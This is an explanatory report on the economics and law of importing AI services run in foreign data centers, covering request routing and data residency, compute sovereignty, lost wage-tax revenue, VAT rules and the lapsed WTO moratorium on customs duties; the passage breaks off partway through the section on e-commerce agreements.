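# Taxing, regulating and securing AI services that run in foreign data centers

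## What it means to import AI work

A country imports AI work when people or firms in it pay for a task done by an AI model on computers abroad, or by a foreign company's model wherever it runs. The task might be a tax return, a translation, a contract review or a piece of software. This resembles offshoring, in which a firm sends its bookkeeping to an office in a cheaper country, except that an AI model does the work instead of people.

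An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which a company sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Customers pay for inference, which means running the finished model to answer their requests. The most capable models come from a few firms, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Chinese companies including Moonshot and Alibaba. The American firms mostly sell access to their best models over the internet, so customers receive answers but not the model itself. The customer's government then has to work out whether it can tax a seller with no office in the country, how far its rules bind that seller, and what happens if the supply stops.

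### One request, from Lisbon and back

An accountant in Lisbon might upload a forty-page lease to an AI service and ask how to enter it in a client's books. The service breaks the text into tokens, short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The model reads these tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. The lease would come to some tens of thousands of tokens. AI services usually bill by the token. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a documentation page for software developers, gives a sample reply to a request for a summary. The reply lists 25 tokens read, 150 tokens written, and the part of the world where the model ran.

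The company that sells her this access is the provider, which need not own the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which fill data centers with specialised chips.

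The accountant seldom chooses which data center runs the model. By default, Anthropic may run a request in any geography where it has capacity. The only alternative it offers on its own service is to keep inference inside the United States, at 1.1 times the standard price. A customer in Lisbon who buys directly from Anthropic therefore cannot choose to have the work done in Europe. Cloud companies also route work across regions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a setting that lets computers in its commercial regions worldwide process a request, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. *HACO* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI systems, describes how a request can enter Microsoft's service in one place while the model runs somewhere else.

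Congestion gives the companies a reason to process requests abroad. *WANSpec* (2026) measured over three days how long one of Anthropic's smaller models took to begin its answer in different AWS regions. For requests from three of the regions, the slow cases (the 95th percentile of waiting time) were shortest when the request went to another continent, because waiting in a local queue took longer than sending the request overseas.

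Customers with a legal reason to care where their data is processed can buy firmer guarantees. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where eligible business customers can have their content stored, but only three where OpenAI will promise to run the model: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even there, the promise covers only the work done on AI chips. Routing, log-in checks and extracting text from an uploaded PDF may still happen elsewhere, so the lease could be partly processed outside Europe.

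The accountant cannot easily check where the inference ran, either. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, notes that the available logs record where a platform admitted and routed a request but do not identify the hardware that ran it. For now, a tax office or regulator that wanted to apply a rule based on where inference runs would be relying largely on the provider's own account.

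The answer reaches Lisbon within seconds, and an invoice follows later. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and customers elsewhere contract with the American company, Anthropic, PBC. So the Lisbon accountant has an Irish supplier for work that a machine in Oregon may have done, while a colleague in Nairobi who sends the same lease has an American supplier.

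### What "foreign" can mean

An AI service can be foreign in several ways, and these can point to different countries. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), notes that even control over computing can be defined by which state has jurisdiction over a data center's site, which country's firm owns the data center, or which country's firm supplied the chips. The model may come from yet another country.

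Suppose the accountant buys Anthropic's model through Amazon and chooses European routing, which AWS says may send her request to Frankfurt. If it goes there, the host country is Germany, and German and EU law apply to the building and what happens in it. Amazon, which runs the building, and Anthropic, which trained the model, are both American companies. The chips almost certainly come from Taiwan, whoever designed them, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Whether this is a European service depends on which of these facts you consider, and different policies act on different ones.

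Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a data center's location and its operator's nationality differ, using 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56 percent. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 percent of value across all projects.

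These numbers are rough because the team stopped collecting data in 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the value. Still, local control would come close to the American share only if nearly all the unidentified operators were local firms.

A country that runs AI on its own computers may still depend on a foreign model. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a country can require data to be stored locally and still rely on foreign cloud services and on models that others have trained. Makers also update their models after launch, so the country depends on them again for each new version.

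### Two powers, and three places to tax

A government with a claim over a provider or a cloud company can order it to hand over data, such as the lease, the question or the answer, or order a cutoff, which makes the company stop serving some or all customers. A demand for data leaves the service running, and the customer may never hear of it. A cutoff ends the work but discloses no data. An accountant with sensitive clients has most to fear from a demand for data, while one who has let her junior staff go and relies on the model every day has most to fear from a cutoff.

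Richardson and colleagues note that several countries, including the United States and China, have laws that oblige their companies to answer such data demands wherever the data is stored. They caution that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Access can also be cut off, as happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats this case as the point at which a theoretical dependence was demonstrated in practice.

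The question of place also arises in taxation. Suppose the provider makes a profit on the Lisbon account. Under taxation by residence, the country where the company has its tax home can tax that profit. Under taxation by source, the country where the income arises can tax it, but for a remote service that could be Portugal, where the customer pays, or Germany, where the machines are. Under taxation by destination, the country where the customer uses the service can tax it, wherever the seller is. The main example is value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses usually collect and pass on to the state.

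Much of the difficulty in taxing AI services comes from the rule on business profits. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), explains that tax treaties since 1928 have let a country tax a foreign firm's business profits only if the firm has enough physical presence there, typically what lawyers call a permanent establishment. An AI provider can serve every accountant in Portugal without having a permanent establishment there.

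The person or company that pays a tax to the government may not be the one who bears it. Economists call the question of who bears it tax incidence. If Portugal put a 5 percent tax on a 100-euro AI bill, the provider might raise its price to 105 euros, and the accountant would bear the tax, or her clients would once she raised her fees. The provider might instead hold the price at 100 euros and keep 95, and its shareholders would bear the tax. Usually the tax is shared, and the split depends much more on how easily customers can go elsewhere than on whom the law names as taxpayer.

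### Where the computers are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is less certain because smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

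Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This figure is based on who owns the chips, while the American 72 percent is based on where they are, so a chip that Amazon owns in Frankfurt counts only towards the first and a chip that CoreWeave owns in Texas counts only towards the second. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind the most advanced systems at about 90 percent, somewhat above the 82 percent total from Epoch's location figures.

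Counting locations makes AI computing look more evenly spread, because a region with a modest number of chips counts the same as a giant one. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a University of Oxford census of nine large cloud companies, which found AI chips in 132 of their 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the EU 27. Nine of the 33 countries had only hardware suited to inference, and none for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The accountant in Nairobi is therefore importing AI work if she uses one of these clouds. Her only domestic option would be a smaller local firm, a group the census left out but which may matter a good deal in its home markets.

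There is much less data on where inference runs. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, but this split doesn't show which countries the computing ran in. The evidence on where demand comes from is better. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. It found that North America accounted for less than half of spending in most of the period. Europe's share was mostly between the mid-teens and the low twenties in percentage terms, and Asia's rose from about 13 percent to about 31 percent.

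Together with the location of the chips, this suggests that the United States exports a great deal of inference. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers and much of the American capacity is used for training.

### What the trade figures show

The national accounts record imported AI work as trade in services, which Hebous and colleagues put at 27.2 percent of world trade in 2024, the highest share since 2005. The relevant category is what they call digitally deliverable services, those a seller could send over a network, such as financial, telecommunications and computer services. In high-income economies, trade in these services has grown from roughly 5 percent of GDP to nearly 11 percent in about two decades. Middle-income countries have seen much slower growth in services trade as a whole.

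Computer services, the category closest to AI, have grown fastest among business services. Between 2005 and 2023, world imports of computer services rose to 5.4 times their initial level, or about 10 percent a year. Imports of business services overall rose to 3.8 times their 2005 level, and royalties and other charges for intellectual property rose to 2.8 times.

A good part of this trade passes through a few countries on paper. IMF researchers identified the seven jurisdictions where the smallest share of the value of exported IT services originates at home. In some of them the domestic share is between 24 and 38 percent, against 85 percent or more elsewhere. These seven, Ireland among them, supplied about 21 percent of digital services imports in 2005 and nearly 29 percent in 2023. People often call such places low-tax conduits. The researchers chose them by value added, not tax rate,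 though they think tax considerations may explain part of the pattern. The Lisbon accountant's payment to Anthropic Ireland would probably count toward the seven's share, as an import from Ireland, wherever the model ran.

None of these series has a line for AI. Statisticians have to approximate even "digital services", because the standard classification does not record them directly. The bilateral data also stop in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold over the next two years, so the trade figures largely predate the AI imports one would want to measure.

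The standard classification also omits two distinctions that matter for tax. It does not separate purchases by businesses from purchases by households, which value-added tax treats differently. It also does not separate sales between unrelated parties from payments within a corporate group, where the group sets the price. US data do make the second distinction, and in 2023 payments between affiliated companies made up 54 percent of US exports of digitally deliverable services and 49 percent of imports.

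Some AI work does not appear in the trade figures. If a provider sells through a subsidiary in the customer's country, the sale is domestic, and only the subsidiary's payments to its parent cross the border. A person who uses a chatbot on a free account also imports inference, but there is no payment for statisticians to record.

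## What happens to public revenue when imported AI replaces paid work

Rich countries collect far more from wages than from company profits, so their tax revenue depends partly on whether firms pay employees or foreign AI providers. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, personal income tax supplied an average of 23.7 percent of tax revenue in 2023, according to Accounting Times' *Labour taxes leading a boost in OECD revenues*. Company tax supplied 11.9 percent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Most personal income tax comes from pay, though some falls on dividends, rents and pensions. Employers and workers also pay social security contributions on wages, which raise more than income tax in countries such as Germany and France.

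Governments have recently relied more on taxing wages. Between 2023 and 2024, personal income tax revenue grew in 28 of 36 OECD countries, and social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 (OECD, 2025). In 2025, income tax plus employer and employee social security contributions made up 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage, the highest level since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

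Across the European Union in 2023, taxes and contributions took 37.0 percent of labor income, while taxes on capital income (mainly profits, rents and interest) took 19.6 percent (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, 2026). Employees received 51.9 percent of value added, which is the value of what an economy produces minus the materials and services bought to produce it. Labor taxes therefore came to about 19 percent of value added, twice the roughly 9 percent from capital taxes.

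### One bookkeeper, two prices for AI

Suppose the Lisbon accountant employs a bookkeeper who costs her 100 a day. The numbers are illustrative and do not follow Portuguese tax law. She pays 20 to the state as employer contributions, which leaves a gross wage of 80. The bookkeeper pays 24 in income tax and contributions and takes home 56. He spends it all and pays 15 percent of it, or 8.4, in taxes on spending. The state receives 52.4 in total.

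That is fairly high, because contributions and income tax make up 44 of the 100, compared with an OECD average of 35.1. At the average share, the state would receive about 45.

Now the accountant buys the same work from a foreign AI provider for 30 and dismisses the bookkeeper. Her profit rises by 70, and a 25 percent tax on that gain yields 17.5. The provider spends 20 on running the model and keeps 10 as profit, which Portugal can't tax. If the provider charges 80 instead, the accountant gains only 20, the tax yields 5, and the provider keeps 60.

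| | AI priced at 30 | AI priced at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the bookkeeper's job | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Tax on the accountant's extra profit | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| **Revenue lost** | **34.9** | **47.4** |
| Tax on the provider's profit, if Portugal could collect it | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Loss that would remain | 32.4 | 32.4 |

The bottom row is the same at both prices. Replacing a worker who costs 100 with a model that costs 20 to run creates a gain of 80, and the price only determines how the accountant and the provider split it. If Portugal could tax both of them at 25 percent, it would collect 20 either way. The remaining revenue loss of 32.4 comes from displacement itself, because the state used to take more than half of a wage and would now take a quarter of a profit.

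The rest of the loss comes from foreign ownership, which accounts for 7 percent of the total when the AI costs 30 and 32 percent when it costs 80. A country facing cheap AI would therefore recover little by taxing the provider, because domestic firms keep most of the gain. Taxing the provider's profit becomes worthwhile when the price gets close to the wage, which is more likely if only a few companies sell models good enough for the job.

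The example leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions exaggerate the loss. The biggest is that the bookkeeper may find another job. The state would then collect 52.4 percent of whatever the new employer spends on him, at the same tax rates. If the AI costs 30, a new job costing 67 would make up the whole loss. If the AI costs 80, the new job would have to cost 90, so even a modest pay cut would leave the state worse off.

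The accountant will also spend some of her gain. If she spends all of her after-tax gain within the country, taxes on spending bring in another 7.9 at the low price and about 2.3 at the high one. Competition might instead force her to cut her fees. She would then lose the extra profit and the state would lose the tax on it, but her clients would have more money, which they would either spend or record as profit. Some AI work also replaces nobody, because the accountant would never have paid a person to do it. However, the state may have to pay the bookkeeper unemployment benefit. The example also ignores any value-added tax on the AI service.

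### A ceiling on what wages can yield

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what happens to labor taxes when this kind of replacement spreads through a whole economy. In their model, capital receives a share *a* of income and labor receives the rest, 1 − *a*. A second number, *e*, measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If *e* is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in take-home pay per hour reduces hours by about 5 percent.

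Raising the tax rate has two effects. The state gets more from each euro of wages, but people work less, and past a certain point the second effect wins. Holding the capital stock and the consumption tax constant, the rate that raises the most money is 1 / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)). Multiplying that by labor's share of income gives the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

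Korinek and Lockwood attach no number to *e* here. With *e* at 0.5, an illustrative value, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when capital's share is 0.4 and 26 percent when it is 0.7. With *e* at 1, the figures are 38 and 23 percent. As capital's share approaches 1, the ceiling goes to zero whatever *e* is. (Strictly, the formula takes the largest sum the tax can raise and divides it by output at that tax rate. A still higher rate could push the ratio up, but only because output would shrink faster than revenue.)

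With *e* at 0.5, governments would reach these ceilings only at labor tax rates of 77 and 87 percent, but revenue problems would begin at the rates they use now. At the EU's current 37 percent, labor taxes would raise about 22 percent of output if capital's share were 0.4, and half that if it were 0.7. To keep collecting today's 19 percent of output from labor at a capital share of 0.7, the EU would need a rate of about 64 percent.

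Revenue in euros may not fall even if labor's share of income does. Korinek and Lockwood expect that AI powerful enough to shrink labor's share this much would also raise output dramatically, so total wages could rise or fall.

Their model describes a closed economy, so its formula can't capture the fall in GDP when imported AI replaces paid work. GDP counts all of the bookkeeper's 100 as Portuguese value added. Once the accountant pays 80 to a foreign provider instead, that 80 is an import, and only her extra profit of 20 remains in GDP. Because the tax base and GDP shrink together, the ratio of tax to GDP understates the lost revenue, and a finance ministry watching only that ratio could miss part of the loss.

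### Is AI already shrinking payrolls?

For tax purposes, total pay matters most. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines US industries through the first quarter of 2026 and finds no decline in total payroll, nor any link between an industry's exposure to AI and a fall in its payroll. One exception is computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models, where payroll has dropped from its late-2022 peak. The paper cautions that payroll data would look the same whether AI had no effect or was spreading too slowly to have changed the totals yet. Any effect should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs.

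*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After controlling for shocks that hit whole firms, it found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. In the August 2026 revision, with data through June, the gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and base pay had not adjusted. The revision found no widespread displacement across the economy.

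How much of the gap AI caused is much less certain. The gap narrows after controlling for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The authors describe their findings as early indicators and make no causal claim. Using monthly unemployment insurance records, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) also found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

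Researchers at the Federal Reserve's regional banks see a similar pattern in unemployment data. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) attributes this to people taking longer to find work rather than losing jobs faster. But *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026) attributes roughly half of the overall fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations, and calls AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

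Other researchers find no significant effect on unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the main US household survey to compare recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when they counted people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

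*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the largest figure in circulation, a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States, from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The shortfall is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the level projected from the 2005–2019 trend. It is a poor measure of AI's effect because, as the study's researchers caution, the trend does not account for higher interest rates or the pandemic hiring boom. White-collar employment has still fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

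AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some office jobs, but it hasn't yet noticeably reduced total wages. The immediate effect on tax revenue is small because the affected workers are few and at the bottom of the pay scale. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 percent of the US labor force, according to the Dallas Fed. The longer-run effect could be larger if young people who aren't hired never become the experienced, higher-paid staff who pay most of the tax.

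All of these studies use American data. If AI cuts American wages, the US Treasury can at least tax some of the profits that AI providers earn in their place. A country that imports its AI and has the same slowdown in hiring would have much less to tax.

### Will the tax base have to move?

The evidence above that payrolls haven't fallen and that OECD tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024 supports the view that existing taxes will cope. There is also a theoretical argument that growth will make up for lost revenue, for which Bastani and colleagues provide the best estimates. In their model of the EU economy, displaced workers always find other jobs, which removes the harshest assumption in the bookkeeper example. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percentage points of private-sector tasks and 2.5 points of public-service tasks. Output then grows by 12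 to 14 percent and wages rise by 2.8 percent. If governments keep public services at their present quantity, the budget deficit shrinks by 1.54 percent of value added.

The condition about public services matters because richer people usually want more health care and education. If governments let provision follow that demand, the deficit in the same scenario grows by 0.87 percent of value added. Almost all of this comes from the difference in tax rates between labor and capital. Labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and every euro that moves from wages to capital costs the state 17.4 cents in tax, so revenue lags the economy by about 0.8 percent of value added. Total tax revenue still rises, but more slowly than the economy and the demands on the budget.

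Defenders of the present system can also argue that benefit spending would fall as a share of output, because pensions and other cash benefits usually follow prices or wages, which would grow more slowly. Bastani and colleagues estimate that benefits would fall by 1.5 to 2.0 percent of value added, more than enough to cover the 0.87 percent shortfall. But the incomes of pensioners and benefit claimants would fall behind everyone else's, and voters might not accept that.

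Korinek and Lockwood think the main tax burden has to shift from labor to consumption. They reason that people spend income whatever its source, so a steady tax on spending reaches the owners of capital as well as workers, without discouraging saving as a tax on capital income would. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all US federal, state and local tax revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) puts more weight on capital taxes, on the ground that capital's share of income is growing.

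Korinek and Lockwood analyze machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, and they say large-scale displacement is not certain, so one objection is that preparing for it may prove unnecessary. Some advocates of preparing for it also overstate the present evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as showing a 16 percent rise in unemployment, but the study measured a relative fall in employment. The paper's stronger argument is that multinational technology companies already move profits to low-tax countries, so a state can lose wage taxes and be unable to tax the profits either. It proposes a tax on AI usage as the remedy.

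Consumption taxes work less well for a country that imports its AI, because they reach the AI company's owners only if those owners spend their money there. Bastani and colleagues model a case in which foreign investors own all the additional capital that automation brings in. The deficit then grows by 2.9 percent of value added, whether or not public services expand, because the income from the new capital goes abroad and escapes both the capital tax and the consumption tax. If the EU could tax that capital where it is used, the deficit would grow by 0.8 percent of value added with expanding services and 0.2 percent with fixed ones.

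This is an extreme case, since some of the new capital would surely be European. But the comparison matters more for a user country than the choice between taxing wages, spending or capital. Moving the right to tax from the owner's country to the user's is worth 2 to 3 percent of value added here, while automation by domestically owned machines adds less than 1 percent to the deficit even in the unfavorable case. The model also makes moving that right look easier than it is, because its foreign-owned machines are in the EU. With imported inference, the machines may be abroad too, and Portugal has no right to tax the profit of a provider without a permanent establishment there.

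## Value-added tax and customs duties on imported AI services

A country that cannot tax a foreign provider's profit can still tax the provider's sales to local customers. Value-added tax (VAT) usually applies where the customer is, so a provider can owe it in a country where it has no staff, office or servers. A business that sells taxable goods or services adds VAT to its prices, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its own suppliers and sends the difference to the tax office. The final buyer, usually a household, cannot deduct the VAT and so bears it.

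### Reaching a seller with no office

Customs officers can hold a parcel until someone pays the VAT on it, but an AI model's answer doesn't pass through customs. VAT law therefore needs a place-of-supply rule to determine the country where a service counts as sold. A common defect, according to Hebous and colleagues, is a rule that treats a service as sold where the supplier performs it. In a country with that rule, a company running its AI service from Oregon would not have to charge VAT but a local competitor would, which would give the competitor a reason to move abroad.

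Newer VAT rules tax most services where the customer is, though hotel stays are still taxed where the hotel is. This works well for AI because the tax office doesn't need to know which data center ran the model. The location of the computers may still matter in countries that treat a server as a business establishment, according to The Tax Adviser's *VAT challenges in AI product development*.

When the buyer is a business, most countries use a reverse charge. The provider sends an invoice without VAT, and the buyer calculates the tax and reports it on its own VAT return. The tax office deals only with a company it already knows. Some countries don't require this reporting if the buyer could deduct the whole amount anyway.

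Households don't file VAT returns, so the provider has to register in the customer's country, charge the tax and pay it to the government. More than 100 jurisdictions now require this of foreign digital sellers, and the average standard rate is about 19 percent. Some require it only above a minimum level of sales, while others require it from the first sale. The provider has to use a billing address, an internet address or payment details to work out which country each customer is in.

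If people buy the AI service through an app store or marketplace, the law may require that platform to collect the tax. Tax offices would much rather deal with one large platform than with hundreds of small software firms.

KPMG's *Taxation of the digitalized economy* (2026) lists several countries that tightened their value-added tax rules for foreign providers in 2026. Botswana now requires foreign providers to register once they sell more than 500,000 pula a year to customers there, and marketplaces must collect the tax for providers that haven't registered. Morocco opened an online portal in June where foreign providers can register, file and pay. Brazil's new rules let the state collect the tax when currency is exchanged to pay an unregistered foreign seller, which gives it some leverage over companies that don't respond to its notices.

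Replacing people with AI can also bring a service into a country's VAT for the first time. The Tax Adviser gives the example of an invented American company, TutorCo, that teaches languages by live video. Tax authorities treat its lessons as personal services supplied in the United States, so it charges its foreign students no VAT. If TutorCo launches a chatbot for conversation practice, many countries would class the chatbot as a digital service and tax it where the student lives, and it might not qualify for the education exemption that some of them offer.

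### Three buyers, one price

Suppose a foreign provider sells AI services to three buyers in a country with a 20 percent VAT, charging each buyer 1 million before tax.

| | Manufacturer | Bank or hospital exempt from VAT | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports the VAT | The manufacturer | The bank or hospital | The provider |
| VAT due | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| VAT the buyer deducts | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
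| Cost to the buyer | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| **Revenue for the state** | **0** | **200,000** | **200,000** |

The manufacturer enters 200,000 as VAT due on the imported AI and deducts the same amount on the same return, so it pays no net VAT on the import. The state loses no revenue, because it taxes the AI's contribution when the manufacturer sells its products. If those sales come to 5 million, all to domestic households, the manufacturer charges 1 million in VAT. It could deduct no VAT on wages, so replacing 1 million of wages with 1 million of imported AI leaves the state's VAT receipts at 1 million. Receipts fall only if customers spend less, which could happen if enough of them have lost their jobs.

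A bank or hospital is in a different position because its own services are exempt. It charges its customers no VAT, and in return it can't deduct the VAT on what it buys. The reverse charge then produces a real tax bill. (Many banks sell some taxable services and can deduct a corresponding part.)

### Employers that can't deduct

Like the bank, many employers of office and professional workers pay VAT on an AI service but none on their own employees' wages, so the tax slightly favors keeping the staff. Hebous and colleagues include financial institutions, educational institutions, public bodies and businesses too small to register for VAT in this group.

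With VAT at 20 percent, staff who cost an exempt bank 1 million are cheaper than an equivalent AI service priced above about 833,000 before VAT. The tax has little effect on the choice when AI is much cheaper than people. In the bookkeeper example, where the worker costs 100, VAT raises the price of AI from 30 to 36, or from 80 to 96. An exempt employer would still save money by switching in either case, but it might not think a saving of 4 worth the trouble.

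VAT also reduces the state's revenue loss. Suppose a private clinic, exempt from VAT but paying 25 percent tax on its profits, takes the place of the Lisbon accountant. If the AI costs 30, the state collects 6 in VAT and 16 in profit tax, and VAT cuts its loss from 34.9 to 30.4. If the AI costs 80, the state collects 16 in VAT and 1 in profit tax, and VAT cuts the loss from 47.4 to 35.4. VAT therefore helps most when AI is expensive, which is also when most of the gain goes to the foreign provider, but even at a price of 80 it recovers only about a quarter of the loss.

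The VAT advantage applies only to work done by an employer's own staff. A clinic that hired an outside bookkeeping firm would usually pay VAT on the firm's bill as well. If the clinic ran an open-weight model itself, it would pay VAT on the chips and electricity but not on its engineers' wages.

Exempt buyers also have the strongest reason to avoid the tax. A bank, for example, might buy AI through a foreign branch and use it at home. Hebous and colleagues therefore recommend extending the reverse charge to services passing between parts of the same company and to purchases by large businesses that haven't registered for VAT. Botswana's new reverse charge covers large unregistered customers and the government.

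### Why the provider's profit escapes

VAT depends on what the customer pays, not on the provider's profit. The state would collect 200,000 in VAT whether serving the households cost the provider 200,000 or 1.1 million. Only countries with a right to tax the provider's income can take a share of any profit.

The provider would bear part of the VAT if it cut its price to keep customers. It has little reason to do this, because rival AI services carry the same tax and customers could avoid it only by buying less.

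A special low VAT rate for AI might not help customers either. Hebous and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a lower rate on e-books would mainly raise publishers' profits. This result may not fully apply to AI, because each answer uses computing time while e-books cost almost nothing to copy, but it is a reason to doubt that providers would pass on a tax cut.

Free accounts have no price on which to charge VAT. Some providers offer free access in exchange for permission to train on users' conversations, but it is unsettled whether this data counts as payment for VAT purposes or how a tax office would value it.

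### What VAT could raise

Hebous and colleagues estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could yield up to about 12 percent of total tax revenue in advanced economies, 3.4 percent in emerging markets and 7.7 percent in low-income countries. For comparison, VAT and sales taxes together account for about 28 percent of tax revenue on average.

The estimates are upper bounds, and their assumptions are generous:

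- They cover digital services sold by domestic firms as well as imports, and domestic sales make up a significant share.
- They treat every service that a seller could deliver over a network as if the seller did so. This includes finance, insurance, telecommunications, computer services and other business services, plus a fifth of health, education and recreational services.
- They assume that collection works perfectly and that buyers and sellers don't react to the tax.

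Imported AI would account for only part of these sums, probably a small part for now, and the estimates do not separate it out. The estimates also include banking and insurance, which many VAT systems exempt, and tax that many domestic suppliers already charge. The extra tax that better rules on foreign AI providers could raise must therefore be far below 12 percent of revenue.

American experience also suggests that making remote sellers collect tax brings modest gains. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that states could require sellers with no physical presence in the state to collect sales tax. States then did so, but revenue rose only modestly at first because many large online sellers were already collecting the tax. A country whose main AI providers have already registered would likewise gain little from stricter registration rules. It would gain more from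 closing gaps in collection from exempt buyers and smaller foreign sellers.

### Customs duties and the 1998 moratorium

A customs duty applies only to imports. A 10 percent duty on the manufacturer's 1 million of imported AI services would come to 100,000, and the manufacturer could deduct none of it. Customers of domestic AI providers would pay no duty, so the tax would protect local providers as well as raise money. Where no local provider sells a comparable model, the manufacturer would probably bear most of the duty.

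Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 to continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. Ministers renewed this moratorium at conferences held roughly every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that it was a political commitment that no member could enforce through the WTO's dispute procedure. It had lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, but members did not object to the moratorium itself either time and later restored it.

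By 2022, India, Indonesia, South Africa and others were threatening to block renewal of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Far more trade had moved online, and they thought the moratorium was depriving them of revenue and of a way to protect their own digital firms. In 2024 ministers agreed that it would end at their next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

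That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States first sought a permanent moratorium, then offered to accept an extension until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members supported the longer extension. Because the WTO decides by consensus, the two objections blocked it, and the moratorium lapsed at the end of the month.

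Members never agreed on whether it had covered services like AI. Jose distinguishes three readings:

- On the narrowest, it protected only the signal, so a country could always have charged duty on the content.
- On a middle reading, it protected products that used to come in physical form, such as films, books and software. A contract review by an AI model would fall outside it, because it is a service.
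- On the broadest, which the United States and many other rich countries support, it protected everything sent over a network, including AI output.

The EU has long argued that services are not subject to customs duties. A government that wants to impose customs duties on AI imports may also have promised, under the WTO's agreement on services, to treat foreign computer services no worse than domestic ones. WTO members have been arguing about whether a duty would break that promise.

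### Who still promises not to charge duties

Two groups have kept the commitment among their own members, both on the broad reading. The first adopted a wider Agreement on Electronic Commerce on March 28, 2026, with a permanent ban on duties between its parties. Australia, Japan and Singapore's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with Interim Arrangements* (2026) put the group at 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade, and later counts put it at 67 members. The members hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

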